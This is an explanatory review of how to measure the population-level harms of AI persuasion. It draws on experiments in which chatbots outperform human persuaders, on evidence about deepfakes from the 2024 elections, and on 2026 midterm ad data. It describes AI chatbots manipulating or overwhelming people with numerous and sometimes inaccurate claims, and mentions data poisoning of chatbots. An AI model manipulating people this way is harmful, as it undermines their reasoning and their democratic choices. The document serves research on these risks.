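# Measuring the population-level harms of AI persuasion: why it is hard and which evaluation designs could work

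## What is a population-level harm from AI persuasion?

AI persuasion is the use of AI-generated text, speech or images to change what people believe, prefer or do. Most research on it concerns chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A political campaign, a company or a foreign government can instruct such a chatbot to argue for one side, and the chatbot can hold many conversations at once. Researchers, regulators and AI developers want to know whether this could harm a whole population, for instance by changing the result of an election or by leaving people with more false beliefs than they would otherwise have had.

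Controlled experiments have produced large effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired online participants with AI systems that argued for a UK policy. After conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, participants agreed with the policy 13.9 points more on a 0–100 scale than people who had chatted about a non-political topic. But no study has shown that AI persuasion changed the result of a national election. According to *Don't Panic Yet*, a review from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the outsized effects that many commentators predicted for the 2024 elections did not appear. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, or that it is effective compared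 with what humans produce.

Both findings can be true, because the experiments cover people who agreed to talk with a persuasive chatbot, while an election result also includes voters who never did. Sceptics such as Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion to remain difficult to achieve even when AI use is widespread. Others may worry that an effect large enough to matter has gone undetected. Testing either position requires first deciding what counts as harm and what unit to measure it in.

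### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

Persuasion is any communication that changes what a person believes, prefers or does. The term is neutral and covers both a doctor talking a patient out of smoking and a candidate winning over voters at a rally. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons, and the other person changes their mind only if the case survives their scrutiny. A manipulator prevents proper scrutiny by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Coercion is different because it removes options instead of changing how a person weighs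 them.

Bengio and colleagues note that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. For example, a chatbot might make only true statements but choose the ones that favour one side, or it might make more claims than anyone could weigh. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments came close to the second case, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Observers may disagree about whether that informs people or overwhelms them.

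Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the subversion of a person's reasoning, which manipulation always involves, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt also succeeds and the resulting change leaves the person worse off, judged by their own interests. Someone who sees through a dishonest pitch for a bad investment suffers no outcome harm, even though the seller tried to manipulate them. If a chatbot frightens someone into taking a medicine they badly need, that person suffers process harm but benefits from the result.

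Process harm and outcome harm require different measurements. Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm by counting manipulative techniques in the model's messages. They use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm, because actually harming participants would be unethical. The EU's AI Act gives more weight to outcomes, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

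A weakness of the stand-in is that a change of mind is not in itself a harm. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment in which conversations with an AI system lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, an effect they call arguably beneficial. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes experiments on perceptions of US crime rates and vaccine safety. People who explored these topics with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate perceptions than people who looked nothing up, and did about as well as people who searched the internet. In Tappin's view, a voter who switches parties after hearing accurate evidence and reasonable arguments has not obviously been harmed. A measured shift is evidence of harm only when combined with a finding about how it came about or the state it left people in.

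### What one would have to count

A population effect is the net change across everyone in a population, including people who never encountered the persuasive message. Akbulut and colleagues point out that harm too slight to matter much to one person may add up to large harm for a society. Several kinds of harm could fit this description, and measuring each requires counting something different.

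Shifted votes are measured as the net number of votes a candidate gained because of AI persuasion. Experiments usually record something weaker, such as a shift in stated preference. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. A voter who moves from 10 to 14 on a 100-point scale of support for Harris will very likely still vote for Trump.

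A campaign can change turnout without changing anyone's opinion. To measure this, a researcher would count who votes and who stays at home, split by the side they favour, because a campaign that keeps equal numbers from each side at home doesn't change the winner's lead in votes. An eight-month advertising experiment on social media, covering 2 million persuadable voters, found small differences in turnout. *Don't Panic Yet* quotes the researchers' remark that their experiment was large enough to distinguish these differences from zero.

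The harm from a particular false belief depends on how many people hold it who would not otherwise have held it. False statements are much easier to count. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran experiments with nearly 77,000 participants and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims by AI systems. But false claims create false beliefs only when people believe them, so we also need to know how well listeners filter them out. The 2026 experiments on expert persuaders are discouraging on this point, because the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

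Lower trust in true information is harder to detect, since it can affect people who have never seen an AI-written message but have heard that such messages are everywhere. Researchers would have to measure how often people reject true reports as well as how often they accept false ones. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, who were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If a survey included only false stories, growing suspicion could therefore look like an improvement.

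Influence may also concentrate among those who control the models. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Rich companies, campaigns and states may get the most capable systems and use them to deepen an existing advantage. Or everyone may have equal access, and developers may gain leverage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A tally of votes or beliefs could miss this concentration. Measuring it would require knowing which companies supply the systems that people talk to about politics, what share of those conversations each supplier carries, and which way each system leans. Hackenburg and colleagues also say the effect could run the other way, if cheap persuasion helps small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

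### How an experiment measures an effect

All these counts depend on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which researchers call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it for a single person, who either talked to the chatbot or did not, but a randomised experiment can estimate it for a group. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group, which receives the message, or a control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and everything else, so the control group shows roughly how the treatment group would have ended up without the message. The difference between the two groups' outcomes is an estimate of the treatment effect.

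In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with 5,198 people. Some talked with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others watched a video of a teacher making the same case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The researchers asked for everyone's opinion straight afterwards and again five weeks later.

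Suppose 1,000 people talk to a chatbot that argues for a policy (the treatment group) and another 1,000 talk to a chatbot about cooking (the control group). Afterwards, 460 people in the treatment group (46%) and 400 in the control group (40%) support the policy. The treatment effect is 6 percentage points. This is different from a 6% increase, since 460 is 15% more than 400. Researchers report differences between percentages in points to avoid that confusion.

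Two groups will always differ a little by luck, so researchers add a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how precise the estimate is. Here it is:

6 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) ≈ 6 ± 4.3 points

The interval runs from 1.7 to 10.3 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. With a hundred times as many people, the interval would be ten times narrower, from about 5.6 to 6.4. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect, but also with every other value inside it.

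The choice of control group determines what an experiment measures. Tappin compares this to drug trials, where a medicine can beat a placebo but not the existing treatment. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points relative to a non-political chat, and AI systems beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. On these figures, a campaign that replaced its canvassers with chatbots and reached the same people would gain 5.9 points, less than half of the chatbots' effect relative to no persuasion. The EU's ban also requires a comparison, since it concerns techniques that lead someone to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin could find no statement in the Act or its guidelines of what "otherwise" refers to.

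### From one conversation to a whole population

In an experiment the researcher makes sure that people meet the message. Outside it, somebody has to win their attention first. The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in 1992 as two steps: a person must receive a message before they can accept it. Chen and colleagues apply this to chatbots, and observe that nearly all earlier research on AI and political persuasion had measured acceptance alone. Adding the missing step, and allowing for the fact that people drift back toward their old views, gives a simple product:

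population effect = share of people exposed × effect per exposed person × share of the effect that lasts

"Lasts" means until the moment that counts, such as election day. The fraction of the effect that lasts can be small. In the follow-up survey by Hackenburg and colleagues, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months. The effect per exposed person also has to be measured in the unit of the harm. For example, a study of votes needs the share of people who switch candidates, which can't be read from an average shift on an attitude scale. The product is a first approximation because it leaves out people who hear the argument second-hand from a friend.

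Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign's chatbot talks to 10% of voters, that 5 in every 100 of them switch to its candidate, and that a fifth of the switches last. The campaign gains 0.10 × 5 × 0.20 = 0.1 points, or 1,000 people in an electorate of a million. If the rival campaign reaches 8% of voters with an equally good chatbot, it gains 800 people, and the net effect is 200. This kind of offsetting is realistic, since *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports experiments in four countries that moved voters in either direction. But subtracting one campaign's effect from the other's works less well for harms other than changed votes. If both campaigns mislead the people they talk to, the votes may cancel out while the false beliefs and the process harm add up.

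Exposure probably deserves the most attention of the factors in the product. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A less persuasive message can therefore have a larger total effect if many more people see it.

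Small results from this product can still matter, because each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. Suppose a million voters are split evenly. If 0.5% of them, or 5,000 people, switch from one candidate to the other, the result becomes 495,000 to 505,000, a margin of 10,000 votes, or one percentage point. Bringing 5,000 new supporters to the polls would move the margin by only about half a point. To get 5,000 lasting switches with the chatbot in the example above, a campaign would have to hold conversations with half the electorate, assuming no rival campaign responded.

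## What did researchers find in the 2024 elections and since?

The 2024 elections were the first worldwide round of voting after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and many officials expected AI to disrupt them. The World Economic Forum ranked AI-generated false information second among the risks most likely to set off a global crisis that year. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared the threat to an "atomic bomb", according to the Munich Security Conference's *AI-pocalypse*. In a survey of AI researchers cited in *Don't Panic Yet*, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. In a Pew poll, more than half of US adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the presidential election. But a week before the vote, TIME (2024) judged that such fears "appear to have been overblown".

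Most reviews published since then agree with that verdict, at least about election results. But the verdict rests mainly on counts of fake images, videos and recordings, which are weak evidence about the fakes' effect on votes.

### Counting deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, produced with AI, of something that never happened. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted before 2024 that deepfakes would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse". They argued that AI makes false content cheaper to produce but not to distribute. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they checked this prediction against every case in WIRED magazine's database of known AI use in the 2024 elections.

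Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate in California had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI avatars as presenters to avoid government retribution. For each of the other 39 cases, which were deceptive, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count of known misinformation about the US election, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut footage, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content.

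WIRED's database could include only cases that somebody had noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 78 is surprisingly low, which could mean either that deepfakes were rare or that many entries are missing. They point out that a separate German Marshall Fund list, started in September 2023, has 133 entries. Neither list would include a voter's private conversation with a chatbot, the kind of persuasion that has produced the large effects in experiments. The cost comparison is similarly limited. An impersonator will record one message for a few hundred dollars, but hiring people to hold a million separate conversations would cost far more.

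Sorting cases by intent to deceive also leaves out persuasion that involves no false claim. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, campaigned with AI-generated cartoon avatars that made him look likable, and won the presidency. Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as a small extension of a long-standing technique. That seems fair, but it doesn't establish whether the avatars won him any votes.

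The effect of even the best-documented deepfake of 2024 is unknown. In January, a recorded call imitating President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, but no one knows how many stayed home because of it. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. Investigators identified the magician and the political consultant who had hired him, and the consultant faced a $6 million fine. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the call could work only on people who believed the president was phoning them personally to ask them not to vote.

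Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had far more data than any outside researcher. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) reported that during the year's major elections, "ratings on AI content related to elections, politics and social topics" made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. Sceptics quote this figure more often than any other. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, concluded that any impact was "modest and limited in scope".

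The figure is a share of fact-checkers' ratings, not of what people saw, and Clegg gives no totals. As he words it, the figure covers all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated, so AI's share of election misinformation alone could be higher. AI's share of views could also differ from its share of ratings. For example, fact-checkers might rate 1,000 false posts, of which 9 are AI-generated. If each of those 9 gets a million views and each of the other 991 gets 10,000, AI accounts for 0.9% of the ratings but nearly half of the views. AI's share of views could also be lower than its share of ratings. The figure leaves out AI content that the fact-checkers did not select or did not recognise, and everything on other companies' platforms. Clegg mentions that fictitious videos about the US election, which US intelligence agencies linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram rather than on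 Meta's apps.

Clegg also reports that Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates in the month before the US election. Many may have been jokes, but they suggest that a lack of interest in making deepfakes doesn't fully explain why there were so few on Meta's platforms.

### From viral posts to election results

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, tracked the elections as they happened through its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. In May 2024, its researchers reported signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that they confirmed just 16 cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes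 that went viral during the UK general election in July.

They found more in the United States, though still what they called "relatively moderate" volumes. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) summarises a study, also commissioned by the institute, of how three prominent deepfakes spread around the US election. One was a parody video in which Kamala Harris seemed to disparage herself and others. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and none looked like a bot. Its spread peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. News organisations helped spread another, a doctored image of a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Trump, while reporting that it was fake.

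In January 2025, Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute reported to a UK parliamentary committee that there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated misinformation had meaningfully affected the 2024 election results (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*). His two main reasons were that there was little of it compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed it often already agreed with it.

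The second reason would explain why few voters changed sides. It doesn't rule out an effect on turnout, because a video that doesn't change supporters' minds might still make them angry enough to vote. The institute's evidence about audiences also seems to come largely from people who shared or commented on the deepfakes, and most people who see a post do neither.

Summaries of this research tend to overstate how certain its findings are. The IET's article opens with the claim that AI-generated disinformation "did not meaningfully impact election results" in the UK, France and the European Parliament. Stockwell told Parliament that nobody had found conclusive evidence of such an impact. This is a weaker claim, because monitoring public posts and news reports could not have detected a shift of a few thousand votes. In *Lessons Learned*, Stockwell (2025) asked for better access to social media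 companies' data so that researchers could assess the threat properly.

### The argument about trust

An unchanged election result is not reassuring if the main damage is to trust. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, made this case in *Disconnected from reality*, published four days after the US election. Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright (2024) drew a random sample of 300 posts on X, YouTube and Reddit that discussed the election and mentioned AI. When users judged whether content was AI-generated, they were wrong in 52% of cases, and they more often mistook real content for fake than the reverse.

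The best-known example came from Donald Trump, who claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. The Atlantic Council (2024) points out that thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own photographs. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, politicians can benefit from dismissing real evidence as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". The same suspicion can also harm ordinary candidates. In the UK, a parliamentary candidate's profile picture looked as if AI software had edited it, so a rumour spread that he did not exist. Stockwell reports that he was real and received online abuse.

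People who post about whether a picture is AI-generated are probably looking at unusually doubtful pictures, and they may be more suspicious than most, so the ISD's 52% does not mean that voters misjudge half of what they see. Jacobs and colleagues do not say how many of the 300 posts contained such a judgement. Even if all of them did, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 58%. The report also gives conflicting figures for how many of the users who misjudged content had tried investigative techniques or AI detection tools, with 13% in one place and 58% in another.

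A larger difficulty is the lack of a comparison. People accused opponents of faking photographs long before generative AI, and a single sample from the autumn of 2024 can't show whether they now do it more often. If they do, the fakes themselves may have made people suspicious, but so may politicians' claims that content is fake, or the months of warnings that many deepfakes were coming. Stockwell and *Don't Panic Yet* both raise the concern that exaggerated warnings could reduce confidence in elections. The ISD has identified a plausible harm that counts of deepfakes would miss, but it has not measured its size.

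### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the only country where a court has annulled a national election partly because of AI. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of the presidential election. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the government released declassified intelligence documents about the campaign, and on 6 December the court annulled the vote. According to OSW's *Romania* (2024), the court found that Georgescu had used "non-transparent and election code-violating digital technologies, as well as artificial intelligence".

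The documents reportedly alleged that a Romanian living in South Africa had spent about €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok, and that 85,000 cyberattacks, probably backed by a foreign government, had targeted election infrastructure. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) notes that the intelligence agencies gave no concrete evidence for either allegation. Georgescu's official declaration listed no campaign spending, which the court found impossible to reconcile with the scale of his online presence.

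*Romanian prosecutors investigate suspected 'troll farm' promoting far-right candidate* (Ernst, 2025) reported that prosecutors were investigating more than 20,000 TikTok accounts that had posted over 2.1 million comments, apparently to make TikTok's algorithm show Georgescu to more people. The comments began on 23 November, so they had about a day to influence the first round. A program can post comments like these without generative AI.

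Romania's general prosecutor later said that Russia had influenced the 2024 presidential election, and spoke of "an inflation of messages online created with artificial intelligence". Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* reports that he was describing a campaign he said was still under way. Neither that article nor IFES's *The Romanian 2024 Election Annulment*, a detailed analysis of the annulment ruling by an organisation that advises on running elections, gives a number for such messages during the election itself. The allegations are much more specific about undeclared money and coordinated accounts than about AI.

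According to the IFES analysis, proving that the campaign changed the result would require evidence of how the interference changed voters' behaviour and whether it changed enough of them to matter. The intelligence reports supplied no definitive proof of either. But a court may not need such proof. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), which sets out European legal standards without judging the facts in Romania, considers it enough to show convincingly that the result could have been different without the irregularities. It considers proof of an actual effect too high a hurdle because the consequences of campaign violations "on the number of votes cannot easily be quantified". Judges can therefore annul an election to protect fair competition even when the effect on votes is unknown. The Romanian ruling is a legal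 finding about how a campaign was run, so researchers can't use it as an estimate of what AI did to voters.

### From 2024 to the 2026 midterms

The uses of AI in elections have changed since then. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, describes attempts during 2025 to lower turnout with AI-generated content, as well as "data poisoning", which means planting false material where chatbots will pick it up and repeat it. US campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a Poynter count reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026). Republican-affiliated groups accounted for about 90% of the ads.

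The comparison implies that the same count for 2024 was less than about $63,000. *Don't Panic Yet* reports that campaigns spent $1.35 billion on online ads with Google and Meta in that year's presidential race. Even if the count missed most AI-generated ads in 2024, that year's elections provide very little evidence about what happens when campaigns invest heavily in such ads.

By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. They ranged from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. More than 70% of the videos did not disclose their use of AI, Fortune (October 2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. A count that relied on disclosure would therefore have missed most of them, and even trained observers will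 probably overlook some undisclosed AI footage as it becomes more realistic.

These totals cover what campaigns made and paid to promote, not voters' own use of chatbots for political information. Ejaz and colleagues (2024), cited in *Don't Panic Yet*, found that 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. That share could have changed a great deal by the midterms, and a count of ads would not show it. None of the midterm figures is an estimate of votes gained or lost.

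### Were the fears overblown?

*Don't Panic Yet*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, reviews reports from the 2024 elections and decades of research on campaigns and the media. It argues that AI-generated misinformation can do damage only if AI helps people who spread falsehoods more than it helps people who spread reliable information, voters notice the false content among everything else competing for their attention, and the content persuades them. Simon and Altay consider attention the main bottleneck. They add that false stories were already plentiful and easy to make, so a larger supply changes little unless people want more of them.

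For the last step, persuasion, researchers can draw on experiments with real voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. The average effect in their nine new experiments was also zero. In the experiment on 2 million persuadable voters, the treatment group saw an average of 754 ads over eight months, with minimal effects. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and detected no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or several other outcomes.

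This is the sceptics' best evidence, because the experiments measured effects, while the deepfake reviews only counted content. But none of the experiments tested generative AI. The findings carry over easily to AI-generated video ads, which reach voters and compete for their attention in the same way as other ads, but less easily to chatbots, which can answer a particular voter's objections. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with chatbots can change minds in experiments, but say that the participants were paid and that it is unclear whether people would engage in the same way outside a study.

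Ecker and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view of misinformation in general. They argue in their *Nature* article, *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, that researchers who play down the threat underestimate the harm. The article appeared in June 2024, before the US election, so it does not assess that year's results, and it covers much more than AI. The two sides are also partly discussing different harms. Widespread false beliefs, or a public that accepts no evidence from the other party, could damage a democracy without changing who wins. PolitiFact's review of the US election includes both views. Bruce Schneier of Harvard says that AI did not drive two of the main false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to hurricanes. Another researcher, Schiff, says that deepfakes did seem to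 stir up hostility between the parties "quite effectively".

Researchers also disagree about why deceptive deepfakes were rare, which affects how far the 2024 findings apply to later elections. Kapoor and Narayanan, like Simon and Altay, emphasise that distribution and demand limit what a deepfake can achieve, and that better AI does not remove those limits. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) argues instead that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because hidden or derogatory deepfakes carried legal and reputational risks. If this is right, deceptive deepfakes could become more common when creators no longer expect to be sued or shamed. The undisclosed ads of 2026 are consistent with this explanation, although failing to label AI-made stock footage is not the same as trying to deceive.

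The evidence supports the sceptics' doubts about the most dramatic forecasts. Journalists, platforms and fact-checkers who counted deepfakes should have seen a flood large enough to overwhelm an election, and they did not. But a smaller effect, such as a shift of half a percentage point in the vote, could decide a close race without showing up in their counts.

### How little of the evidence concerns effects

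The evidence falls into three classes, according to what the researchers measured.

| What was measured | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 78 cases in WIRED's database; less than 1% of fact-checkers' ratings at Meta; 16 viral cases in the UK; 220 AI videos in the US midterms | How many people saw it |
| Views | More than 16 billion views of posts on X about AI and the US election, by the ISD's estimate; the spread of three US deepfakes | Whether it changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour |
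| Effects | Field experiments on conventional campaigning, such as those that Kalla and Broockman combined | Whether AI would do better or worse in a real election |

The figures for views are weaker evidence than they seem. The ISD's 16 billion covers views of every post on X that its researchers identified as discussing AI in connection with the election, including posts that exposed fakes or complained about Amazon's voice assistant. One heavy user can also account for thousands of views, so the figure doesn't show how many people saw the posts. The $187 million spent in the midterms bought views, but the total doesn't show how many views it bought or who the viewers were.

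According to Gilbert + Tobin, 48% of US respondents to one survey felt that political deepfakes had influenced their decision about whom to vote for. This figure doesn't measure how many votes deepfakes changed, because people cannot observe how they would have voted otherwise, and someone who felt more certain about a choice already made could also have answered yes. If deepfakes had changed the votes of close to 48% of Americans, experiments on political advertising would be a very poor guide to elections.

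None of these reviews, court documents or advertising counts contains an estimate of how many votes AI-generated content changed in a real election.

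## How persuasive is AI in controlled experiments?

Experiments can measure AI's effect on the people who take part, which counts of posts and ads can't do. In the largest recent experiments, talking to a chatbot for a few minutes typically moved people's opinions on policies by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. These conversations also made people more likely to sign real petitions and give away real money. What we can conclude from these results depends on how the researchers ran the experiments.

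### One experiment from recruitment to result

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited participants for their experiments on expert persuaders through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them about £12 an hour. Each participant read one of ten positions on UK policy and answered three questions about it on 0–100 scales. The researchers used the average of the three answers as the participant's starting attitude.

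The researchers' website then randomly assigned each participant a chat partner, either an AI system or a person, who argued for the position. The control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. They exchanged up to ten rounds of messages, with the option to leave after two, and then answered the same three questions again. Many took part more than once, so 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations across the four studies.

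The researchers estimated the effect by comparing the groups' final attitudes, adjusting for each person's initial attitude. Suppose that people who start at 40 end at 41 in the control group and at 55 after talking to the AI. The effect is 14 points, not 15, because the one-point rise would have happened anyway. The study's estimate for AI was 13.9 points.

This is an average, so it does not mean that 13.9% of people changed their minds. The average would be the same if everyone moved by about 14 points or if a quarter of them moved by 56 and the rest did not move. Of those who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of human persuader.

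| Persuader | Who they were | Effect (points, relative to neutral chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 Prolific workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better in major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 |
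| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI | 13.9 |

The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A coaching tool also let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average. The size of AI's lead over the uncoached debaters is less certain. It was 4.6 points in one analysis and 6.0 in another.

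These results all come from typed conversations between strangers. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied, and canvassers usually talk to people in person. The results therefore don't show that AI would be more persuasive than a canvasser on a doorstep or a friend the voter trusts.

### Voters and candidates

Opinions about well-known candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Afterwards, people whose chatbots had supported opposing candidates differed by 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland on a 0–100 scale of preference between the two candidates.

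These figures combine the effects of two opposing chatbots. If both were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the gap, or roughly 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland. The Canadian and Polish effects are therefore further below the 13.9 points for UK policies than the combined figures make them appear.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the US result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

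People's preferences can shift without changing their votes, so Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, the share choosing Kamala Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the equivalent difference for Mark Carney was 8.4 points. Stated intentions may differ from actual votes, but they are closer to the harm in question than preference scores are.

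The biggest shifts were on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which many voters had probably thought about less than they had about Donald Trump. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it (95% confidence interval 17.0 to 28.5). The sample is small, but the result suggests that AI could matter more in referendums and little-known contests than in a presidential race.

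### Chatbots against campaign ads

Chen and colleagues found that chatbots based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no more persuasive than videos, including real campaign ads. Newer models have since been more persuasive than videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models released in 2025. Chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees by 20.3 points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5.

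The 20.3 points refer to the share of people who support the policy, so they can't be compared directly with the 13.9 points on an attitude scale. The same experiment was meant to include an ad against raising the minimum wage, but participants saw a blank page because of a technical fault. The researchers substituted the ad's effect from their 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two samples. The ad moved an estimated 5.9% of people, and the chatbots moved 13.6%. This comparison is weaker than the one on immigration because the two groups come from different experiments.

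People also spent more time with the chatbots than with the ads. The median conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, and a campaign could show someone several ads in the time it takes to read and answer those messages. The experiment compares the effect of one conversation with that of one ad, rather than their effects per minute of attention.

In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. These averages have wide margins of error, partly because the effects varied a lot between issues and between the two sides of each issue. But the order was the same on both issues, and an earlier Claude model had also come first in August.

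### Does AI persuade by supplying more information?

In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI systems answered in less than a second and wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested AI systems limited to about the debaters' speed and length. These systems no longer had a detectable lead over the coached debaters (the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and they were 4.2 points less persuasive than AI without the limits.

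The researchers think longer replies are more persuasive because they contain more information. The slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across 13 groups of conversations, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have picked better arguments or expressed them better, which a count of claims doesn't measure.

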